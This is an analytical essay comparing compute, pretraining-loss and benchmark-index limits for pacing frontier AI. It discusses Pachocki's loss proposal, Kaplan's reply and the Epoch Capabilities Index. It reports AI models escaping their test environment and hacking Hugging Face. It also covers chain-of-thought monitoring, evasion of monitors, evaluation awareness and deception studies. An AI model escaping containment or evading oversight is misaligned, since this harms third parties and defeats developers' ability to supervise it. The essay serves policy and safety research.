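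Linking the threshold to the largest training run can give a predictable workload to an agency that has to review every model above it. But the threshold then rises as training runs grow, when it would have to fall to offset efficiency gains. If the largest run grows 4× a year and efficiency improves 3× a year, the effective compute of a model just under the threshold grows 12× a year. If developers stop making their runs larger and rely entirely on better algorithms, the threshold stays the same while the models below it keep improving.

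The design works even less well as a cap. Suppose no run may be more than twice as large as the biggest one to date. Each run that reaches the limit doubles it, so a few companies could raise it several times in a year. Allowing only one increase a year would prevent this, but the rule would then limit the growth of raw compute without accounting for efficiency.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more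 of the algorithm research, even if training runs do not grow much.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further the same day. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes his view that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single training run, and without slowing its research. Developers would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but the size of one run would no longer indicate how capable the model was.

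If Kaplan is right, a cap of 10^26 FLOP per model would barely slow such a developer. That would also undermine one of Heim and Koessler's main arguments for raw compute, that developers can't easily circumvent it because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. They made this argument for a given architecture and training algorithm, and they expected efficiency to improve gradually.

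Nesov points out that McCandlish's disclosure was about most of the year's releases, so Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guesses that the models below that level include Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0. He also expects Anthropic's next big pretraining run, now postponed to January 2027, to use around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, the strongest models still come from the largest runs, and a raw cap of 10^26 FLOP would affect them.

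By Nesov's own figures, this may not last. He supposes that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that improvements since then have made pretraining about three times as efficient. A developer with those improvements could match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP, and one more small gain would bring the compute needed below the cap. These figures are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic has not published totals for individual models.

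In the same thread, backslashN reports a clarification on social media that the figures include post-training. If so, the count for pretraining alone, which Heim and Koessler would use, must be lower still.

### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models, and says that relying on it has already left one serious incident outside regulation. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

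That phrase need not refer to the number of FLOP. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. If the law excluded those models because of their stage of development, a lower FLOP threshold would not have been enough to cover them. The incident is therefore weaker evidence against the 10^26 threshold than the disclosure about Claude is.

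### Whether 10^25 would restore the limit

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. This comparison is a guess, since he cannot see other companies' figures. Still, Anthropic is asking for a rule that would cover more of its own models, and he says publishing the required information is a competitive disadvantage.

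The proposal makes sense for a threshold. In April 2025, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have increased the number of public models covered from 2 to about 30. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, the same change would only about double the number by the end of 2028, from 81 to 165. Many of the additional models would be far from the frontier, but limiting the rule to large developers would exclude some of them, and developers of the rest would only have to do some extra testing and reporting.

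A cap of 10^25 FLOP would be both too strict and too lenient. Kumar and Manning put Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in their data, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cap would prohibit retraining that model by the original method. But if efficiency has improved 2.7× a year since then, a developer using 2026 methods could stay within the cap and train a model with about four times Gemini Ultra's effective compute. If the improvement were 10× a year, the model could have 200 times as much.

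Further cuts would make the cap tighter but harder to enforce. At the speed in the hardware example, a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 chips, and one of 10^24 needs about 290. With each tenfold cut, inspectors must watch clusters a tenth of the size. backslashN raises this worry about Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. The plan treats publication as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the advances. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumes, a secret project would be easier to run, and another commenter in the thread concludes that a pause could not last as long.

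Lawmakers could set a higher FLOP threshold and add a clause for efficient models. Some versions of SB 1047, the broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models at the threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but is willing to accept it. The clause would cover a strong model trained with little compute, but only if regulators had an agreed way to compare capabilities, which raw FLOP was supposed to make unnecessary. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, not just the size of a single training run.

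## The case for a limit set in pretraining loss

Anthropic and OpenAI began using effective compute in their safety policies in 2023. Anthropic said it would run new tests for dangerous capabilities once effective compute had risen 4×, and OpenAI said it would do so after a 2× rise. Neither company defined the unit well enough for an outsider to check the result. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on pretraining loss itself, which would need no conversion into FLOP.

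### The 4× and 2× triggers

Anthropic's definition of effective compute, which Larsen quotes, covered improvements in both pretraining and fine-tuning. But the company suggested tracking them with measures such as loss on a test set, which misses gains from post-training. OpenAI also promised tests after any "major algorithmic breakthrough", a phrase the company had a lot of room to interpret.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the factor of 4 but applied it to automated tests in risk-relevant domains. The company would also run a full assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated, because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. The officer in charge of the policy could order an assessment at any time. If none of these conditions applied, the model needed no further testing.

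The 4× trigger had attracted criticism in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new model solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the previous flagship. For each problem, the model had to understand an open-source codebase and change it, for example by fixing a bug, based on a description in ordinary language. Anthropic said the new model was more capable than Opus but had not reached the 4× trigger for its full set of evaluations.

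Both statements could be true. On the earlier example curve, with α = 0.05, a fourfold rise in effective compute lowers reducible loss by only 6.7%, and post-training can raise a coding score without lowering loss. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had measured correctly, because it had not published its method. But a skill that matters for autonomous AI had improved greatly without setting off the trigger. Critics suggested lowering the trigger, or promising to revisit it whenever a model beat its predicted score by some margin, such as 10%.

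The vague definition also left room for a series of smaller steps. Developers often train a small model on more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. Suppose a developer trains three models in turn:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | N | 20N | 120N² | Baseline |
| B | N/3 | 180N | 360N² | About the same as A |
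| C | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² | Better |

Model B uses three times as much compute as model A, and model C uses three times as much as B. If the developer multiplies raw compute by a fixed factor for its algorithms, neither step reaches the 4× trigger, although C uses nine times as much compute as A. If it infers effective compute from measured performance, A and B have the same effective compute and the step from B to C is 9×, which sets off the trigger. Anthropic had not said which method it used.

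Larsen would rather state triggers as test scores than in effective compute, for example by running the full evaluations after every 5% gain on a simple benchmark. He accepts that benchmarks are easier to game than FLOP. But effective compute also has to be estimated from some benchmark, so a developer could make a model do badly on that benchmark and report no increase. Pachocki's proposal also sets the limit directly in a measured score, but he uses loss.

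### Why Pachocki chose loss

Pachocki thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because an ideal code can store a token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. Dividing the loss by ln 2 therefore gives the average number of bits per token. A million tokens of text would compress to about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99, and to about 124 kilobytes at a loss of 0.69. A model can only save that space by finding more of the regularities in the text, which in a codebase include what the programs do.

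Pachocki's evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, which the company scored on text from its internal codebase. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the capabilities that Pachocki associates with each level. The perplexities in the table follow from the losses.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
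| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning, the starting point for reasoning models |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |

Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities when log-perplexity falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. At the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate for the period since February 2026, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in just over six. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take almost three years.

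The table shows that capability rose as loss fell, but it can't be used to predict which capabilities will appear at a particular loss. Pachocki matched capabilities to levels after seeing the models. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale. OpenAI also improved its post-training over the same years, so pretraining doesn't account for all of the improvement in mathematics. If the trend continues, it is reasonable to expect surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, but no theory singles out that range.

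Pachocki prefers loss to task-specific benchmarks because models soon score near the maximum on these benchmarks, which then stop measuring progress. Loss has provided the same scale since GPT-3.5.

He also expects, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, that loss will remain useful "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". A rule about inputs, such as the number of researchers or the compute for one run, depends on a certain relationship between those inputs and progress. If AI systems take over the research, a company could find better training methods much faster with the same staff and chips. The resulting models would still have lower loss, so a loss limit would still apply to them.

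According to Cornelißen, Pachocki describes how solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread almost as soon as OpenAI switched to a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research, perhaps from 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep pace.

### Common limits tied to a safety milestone

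Pachocki proposes that frontier developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. An industry standard would specify an initial limit and the concrete achievement needed to go beyond it. Once developers had met that milestone, they would set the next limit in the same way.

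Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and a monitor reads this text for signs that the model is planning something harmful. Pachocki expects today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models approach the window. He also expects models to become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. He wants developers to agree by then on how to evaluate such models and how to attack each other's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

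Unlike a fixed date, a milestone ties the length of the delay to progress in safety. But companies would have to decide what makes a new monitoring method good enough, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement, and each would gain commercially from a lenient standard. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, developers would either stay at the initial limit for a long time or accept weak evidence.

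The proposal is still an outline. Pachocki gives a range in which he expects new capabilities but does not say that the initial limit should be there. Larsen and colleagues point out that he does not say who would adjudicate. OpenAI staff defending the post online said it was not a specific proposal, although Pachocki had taken the unusual step for his company of publishing the losses of 13 models. He acknowledges that the disclosure tells competitors more about OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify it.

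### Four weaknesses he concedes

Pachocki lists four problems with his own measure. One is that companies are hard to compare, since each measures loss on its own data. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared data set.

Loss also doesn't measure ability at particular tasks. It is an average over all the tokens in a text, so a regulator can't tell from it whether a model can design a pathogen or break into a network. Cornelißen observes that loss is useful only to someone who already believes that lower loss brings new capabilities.

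Loss is not an exact measure even of how accurately a model predicts text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose one model gives every correct token a probability of 0.6. Its top guess is always right, and its loss is 0.51. A second model gives the correct token a probability of 0.95 nine times out of ten and 0.05 the rest of the time. Its top guess is right only 90% of the time, yet its loss is 0.35. Differences like this may largely average out across many models and a long text, but a limit has to work for each individual model.

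Pachocki's critics worry most that loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. Training a model to reason step by step greatly improves its capabilities without lowering its loss. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to turn into a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. That system could then probably build even smarter ones despite a cap on loss.

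Finally, nobody knows how low loss can go. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 on OpenAI's text removes 15% of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.30, but 44% if the floor is 0.60, which might be a far bigger advance. Evenly spaced limits could therefore allow larger and larger jumps in capability.

Larsen and colleagues think the unknown floor and the missing link to tasks make it harder to decide when to slow down. They want a slowdown now, because they consider alignment, security and society's preparations inadequate, so neither problem changes their view of the proposal. Someone who wanted to wait for a specific danger would have more reason to object, since they couldn't tell from a loss figure whether it had arrived.

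### A cap on effective compute without the conversion

On a fixed text, a reference recipe has one scaling curve, and each loss above the curve's floor corresponds to one amount of compute. A rule that no model may have a loss below 0.70 on that text therefore also caps effective compute in pretraining. The cap applies equally whether a developer reaches 0.70 with more chips, a better network design or cleaner data.

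The main advantage of a loss limit over a limit in raw FLOP is that it accounts for gains in training efficiency. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a large part of the recent acceleration. Anthropic's disclosure two weeks later supports this, since a raw cap of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of its 2026 Claude models. A loss limit would have applied to them regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

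A loss limit also avoids most of the arguments about scaling curves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the floor is 0.30 and a developer at 0.76 wants to know how much room it has before it reaches 0.70. In FLOP-equivalents the answer depends heavily on the exponent:

| Assumed α | Increase in effective compute from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 33× |
| 0.05 | 16× |
| 0.06 | 10× |

A regulator that capped FLOP-equivalents would have to choose one of these rows. With a loss limit, it could measure the model's loss and check whether it was below 0.70, without having to freeze a reference recipe, retrain obsolete models or extrapolate a curve.

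The developer could also tell in advance whether a model would cross the limit. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The developer could use small runs to predict the final loss of a large one, check the prediction during training, and stop if the model was about to cross the limit. A cap on benchmark scores would be harder to plan for, because much of the score depends on post-training that hasn't happened yet.

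A loss limit requires developers to measure loss on the same text and in the same units. They can report loss per character, which removes the effect of different tokenisers. Choosing the text is harder, because a model that saw it in training would have a misleadingly low loss. Ivanov compared open-weight models using only text from after all of their knowledge cutoffs. A regulator could do the same, but it would need new text for each generation of models, and some texts are easier to predict than others. It could adjust for this by testing a few old models on every new text. It would also need access to the model as it was at the end of pretraining, which is usually not the version a company releases.

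A loss limit is a poor way to control a rate of growth, because a fixed yearly drop in loss removes a larger share of the reducible loss as models improve. With a floor of 0.60, a drop of 0.022 would remove 14% of the reducible loss for a model at 0.76 and 24% for one at 0.69. By contrast, a rule that effective compute may double each year has roughly the same meaning at every level, provided the reference curve is good. Loss therefore suits Pachocki's plan, in which developers stop at an agreed level, better than it would suit a permanent limit on the rate of growth.

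### Support for the proposal and the conditions attached

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. He connected it to the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards, and hoped the field could agree on common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR was very glad that OpenAI had released the data and hoped other companies would do the same. She called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around in many possible pacing schemes. This doesn't commit her to any particular limit.

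Mowshowitz considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several, but he thinks it leaves out at least half of what matters because it covers only pretraining. He doesn't see the lack of comparable figures between companies as a reason to wait. He argues that the most useful information at first is how loss changes within one company's family of models, which every frontier developer could publish immediately. This would be enough for monitoring, but a common limit would need comparable figures, because otherwise each company would be working to a different standard.

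Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They conclude that it "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals". Their support depends on several judgements:

- A limit would still slow progress, even if only for a time. The overhang of unused algorithmic gains would make it harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighed the time gained.
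- Companies could game the measure, but others would probably notice blatant cases, and the industry could then improve the standard.
- The gap in post-training makes the proposal incomplete. It would make the proposal harmful only if a loss limit took the place of something better, and they think that a working standard would more likely help people add further limits.

They want a reasonable third party to decide whether a company has complied, and would prefer a rule that also limited algorithmic research. Their third judgement is the hardest to verify, because it concerns politics more than technology. Governments and companies might treat a loss limit as the start of a system of controls, or might decide it had dealt with the problem.

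The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Ivanov estimates from 19 open-weight reasoning models that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range from 35% to 75% of the current speed. He is not sure the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into post-training.

Davidmanheim thinks a company would find it harder to game loss than most other plausible metrics, short of deliberate sabotage, but he considers any limit on pretraining alone fundamentally insufficient. Given the risks, he would start by stopping all training until rules were agreed. Stein-Perlman thinks restricting which models companies may create is a bad way to slow AI down, and that perplexity is a bad way to decide which models to restrict. He would rather cap the compute available for AI research or make companies wait before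 deploying new models.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, published his company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw drawbacks to using it as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out. He argued that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Companies could also deliberately worsen their loss figure with almost no harm to the model.

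Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit could make AI less safe. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues would leave developers free to continue post-training and treat this as a gap that later rules could fill. On Kaplan's account, developers would shift to post-training as soon as the limit took effect, so those rules would be needed from the start. He would still track loss, along with the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

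## The case for a limit set in benchmark scores

A limit on benchmark scores would apply to the finished model, after post-training, because this is the version that people use and that could do harm. A criminal planning a cyberattack gets the same help from a capable model whether its developer used more chips, cleaner data or more reinforcement learning. Supporters would therefore measure what the model can do.

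Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how much a limit on pretraining can miss. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, 25 days later, R1, which started from the same pretrained model but had far more reinforcement learning in reasoning. On Epoch AI's capability index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. The best models without such training had been gaining about 6 points a year, so post-training added about a year's progress with no change in pretraining loss.

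No single benchmark would work as a limit for long. Epoch AI finds that the best models tend to all score near a benchmark's maximum within one to three years. The main candidate for a limit is therefore the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined score that Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks.

### How Epoch AI builds the index

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each AI model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

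score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
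| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and model Q scores 90% on the old test and 27% on the new one. By the formula, Q is 22 points above the old test's difficulty and 10 points below the new test's, so the new test is 32 points harder. Model P was run only on the old test and scored 50%, so it is level with that test's difficulty. Model R was run only on the new test and scored 73%, so it is 10 points above that test's difficulty. R is therefore 42 points ahead of P, although they have no test in common.

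Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so fewer than one in five possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute. To enter the current index, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%.

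The formula depends only on the gap between C and D, so no predicted score would change if we added 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Differences between index scores are meaningful, but a single score means nothing by itself, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

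### Converting points into compute

To turn a score into effective compute, researchers need to know how many points a developer would gain from more compute alone. They take models of similar date, ideally from one family that a developer trained by the same recipe at several sizes, and fit a line:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the training method. The models need to be of similar date because compute and algorithms have improved together. If the line were fitted to models from different years, k would include gains that came from better methods.

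Multiplying k by ln 10, about 2.3, gives s, the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. A gap between two models then converts as follows:

ratio of effective compute = 10^(gap / s)

Suppose a reference model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 140, and a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP scores 152, which is 12 points higher.

| Points per tenfold compute | Value of a 12-point gap | Effective compute of the new model | Compute multiplier |
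|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16× | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 |
| 15 | 6× | 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP in effective compute would prohibit the new model at 10 points per tenfold increase and allow it at 15.

Both rates are plausible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. On today's scale, the average is about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, ranging from 7 for Llama 3.1 to 11 for Llama 2. More recent scores from Epoch AI suggest higher rates for the same families. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 now scores 15 points higher than the 7-billion one, and it used about ten times the compute because Meta trained both on the same amount of text. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 gives about 8 points, and at that rate a 12-point gap would correspond to 32 times the compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026),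 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a value equivalent to about 15.

All the Llama models are well behind the frontier, and the rate may differ for larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. A regulator could require companies to disclose these figures. But it would also need models of several sizes with the same post-training, and companies often distill their small models from larger ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models because their own training compute does not explain their scores.

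### Capping the index itself

A regulator could avoid the conversion by setting the cap in index points. It would not need to choose a value for s, keep a reference recipe or know how much compute a company had used. It could also explain the cap in terms of actual tests. At 150 points, for example, a model should score about 72% on ARC-AGI.

A cap on the index can also limit how fast scores rise. Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A limit of 7 points a year would halve that rate. In effective compute, the same limit would allow growth of 5× a year if 10 points match a tenfold increase, but only 2.9× if 15 points do. Negotiators who cared about the pace of capability would have no reason to settle how many points match a tenfold increase.

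A cap on benchmark scores would, however, lose the advance warning that FLOP and loss provide, because much of a model's final score depends on post-training. To enforce the cap through the supply of chips, a regulator would still have to convert it into the number of chips a company may use.

A company could test a model repeatedly during post-training and stop before it crossed the limit. But the company would still have the pretrained model, and the company or a thief could later take it past the limit with more post-training. That could happen quickly, since DeepSeek's two releases were less than a month apart. This risk is a good reason to keep measuring loss even if the binding limit is in index points.

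The rule would also have to specify how to run the tests, because a model's score depends on the tools it has and how long it can reason. For the chart it published in December 2026, Anthropic tested its own Claude models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public settings, 机器之心 reports. That might be reasonable for a research chart, but a common limit would have to test every company's models under the same conditions.

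### Kaplan's proposal

Kaplan wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people can no longer supervise the process. He would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and, according to 机器之心, also track:

- the model's capability after post-training, using an index such as the ECI;
- its performance in tests of whether it can evade monitoring;
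- how far AI is speeding up AI research, and how much people are still involved.

An index score would reflect gains from reinforcement learning that loss doesn't measure. Kaplan also thinks that lowering its index score would hurt a company's business more than worsening its loss would.

Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains. Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, has an AECI of 179.4, while an unreleased model from November has 186.3. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A limit that applied only to released models would not cover the strongest model Anthropic is using internally.

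The two versions of the index can give the same model substantially different scores. GPT-4.5 scores almost the same on both, with an AECI of 137 and an ECI of 137.6. But Fable 5 has an AECI of 169.9 and an ECI of only 162.5, a difference equal to about six months of progress at Epoch AI's rate. Companies would have to agree on one set of benchmarks before they could set a limit.

Tests of evasion cover a danger that a general score does not. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is somewhat less readable, and Anthropic has found that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked. Kaplan expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch. Evasion tests would check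 whether monitors do improve, and a model could fail these tests while its index score was still below the limit.

The effect of AI on research is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its actions and how the company divides its compute. In one week of July 2026, AI-led work used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how much faster research went.

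In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, and they see evidence that it has been rising. If it keeps rising, the same number of points will speed up research more, and an ECI limit that seemed safe when companies agreed to it could become too loose. Kaplan's separate measure of research speed could detect that change.

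To check the figures, Kaplan relies on independent evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. They could test unreleased models, which are the most likely to speed up AI research. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they do not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

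Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's assessors, studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Among other things, they will examine whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subverting oversight, which is close to what Kaplan's evasion tests would measure. OpenAI has set rules for their access and will let Apollo Research describe the limits publicly.

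Kaplan also supports Dario Amodei's idea that a company should wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research into more capable AI. The wait would give evaluators time to finish their tests before the model could contribute to its successor, and would partly make up for the late arrival of index scores.

### Rules triggered by index points

Other proposals use the index to adjust or trigger rules about compute. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the government require companies to use a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, to run models for outside users. Companies would also have to use a minimum share, such as 25%, for safety work and publish nearly all of the code and results from that work. The government would then measure capabilities,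 for example with the ECI and some private benchmarks, and adjust the minimum shares based on the results.

Under this plan, no model is illegal because of its score, so an error of a few points does less damage than it would under a cap. But the government would have to notice quickly if progress sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a method for detecting this on simulated data. The method usually detected a doubling in the rate of improvement within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. A government that tightened the rules after every alarm would often do so for no reason, and the paper recommends combining the method with other evidence.

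In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, forum user ptd (2026) proposes that companies promise to devote a set share of their compute to safety when their models reach a given score, and to raise that share as models improve. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost.

ptd derives the figure of 205 by comparing the damage from the Chernobyl disaster with that from arguably the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. ptd puts the cost of Chernobyl at $700 billion and that of the hack at $3 billion to $6 billion, which makes Chernobyl 117 to 233 times as damaging, or about seven to eight doublings. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, had an ECI of 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes by analogy with METR's time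 horizon, AI could cause damage on Chernobyl's scale at 203 to 208 points.

ptd admits that the assumption about doubling is heavily simplified, and the result depends on it. If danger doubled every 10 points instead, the same calculation would give 238 to 248. That is far beyond 210, the score at which the AI Futures Project's model expects AI to outperform top human experts. ptd also concedes that 25% is very little to ask for so close to that level, but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent. Anthropic used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety work in the July week it measured, so 25% of the same total would be a fourfold increase.

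The commitment would need to specify the index as well as the score. ECI and AECI differ by more than 7 points for Fable 5, so a company could pass 205 on one scale months before it did on the other.

### Saturated tests and hidden skills

Pachocki prefers loss partly because benchmarks saturate. Combining benchmarks into an index delays the problem, but the index still needs a supply of harder tests. A model 30 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty should score 99.8% and one 40 points above it 99.98%, so the test can't separate them. A benchmark with a wider mix of easy and hard questions works over a larger range, as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, but it has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier. Adding questions would help, although very hard ones are expensive to write.

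New tests take time to become useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them yet. Among the strongest recent models, uncertainty also tends to grow with the score, which matters because a cap would apply to the highest scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.1 is 2.3 points wide, partly because the model's score is so close to that of GPT-5, one of the two fixed points. The interval for Fable 5 is 6.5 points wide (159.3 to 165.8), which is more than five months of progress at 14 points a year.

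Supporters can reply that the index does not depend much on any particular set of tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with a capability measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. This is good evidence that both measure something general. But even with a correlation that high, the two could differ by several points on an individual model, and a regulator would have to rule on individual models.

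The other main objection is that a model can have a dangerous skill and still get a low general score. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from November 2023, scores 96, while Yi-34B, a general model of similar size released the same day, scores 117. A company could likewise build a model for hacking or biology that stayed well below a general limit.

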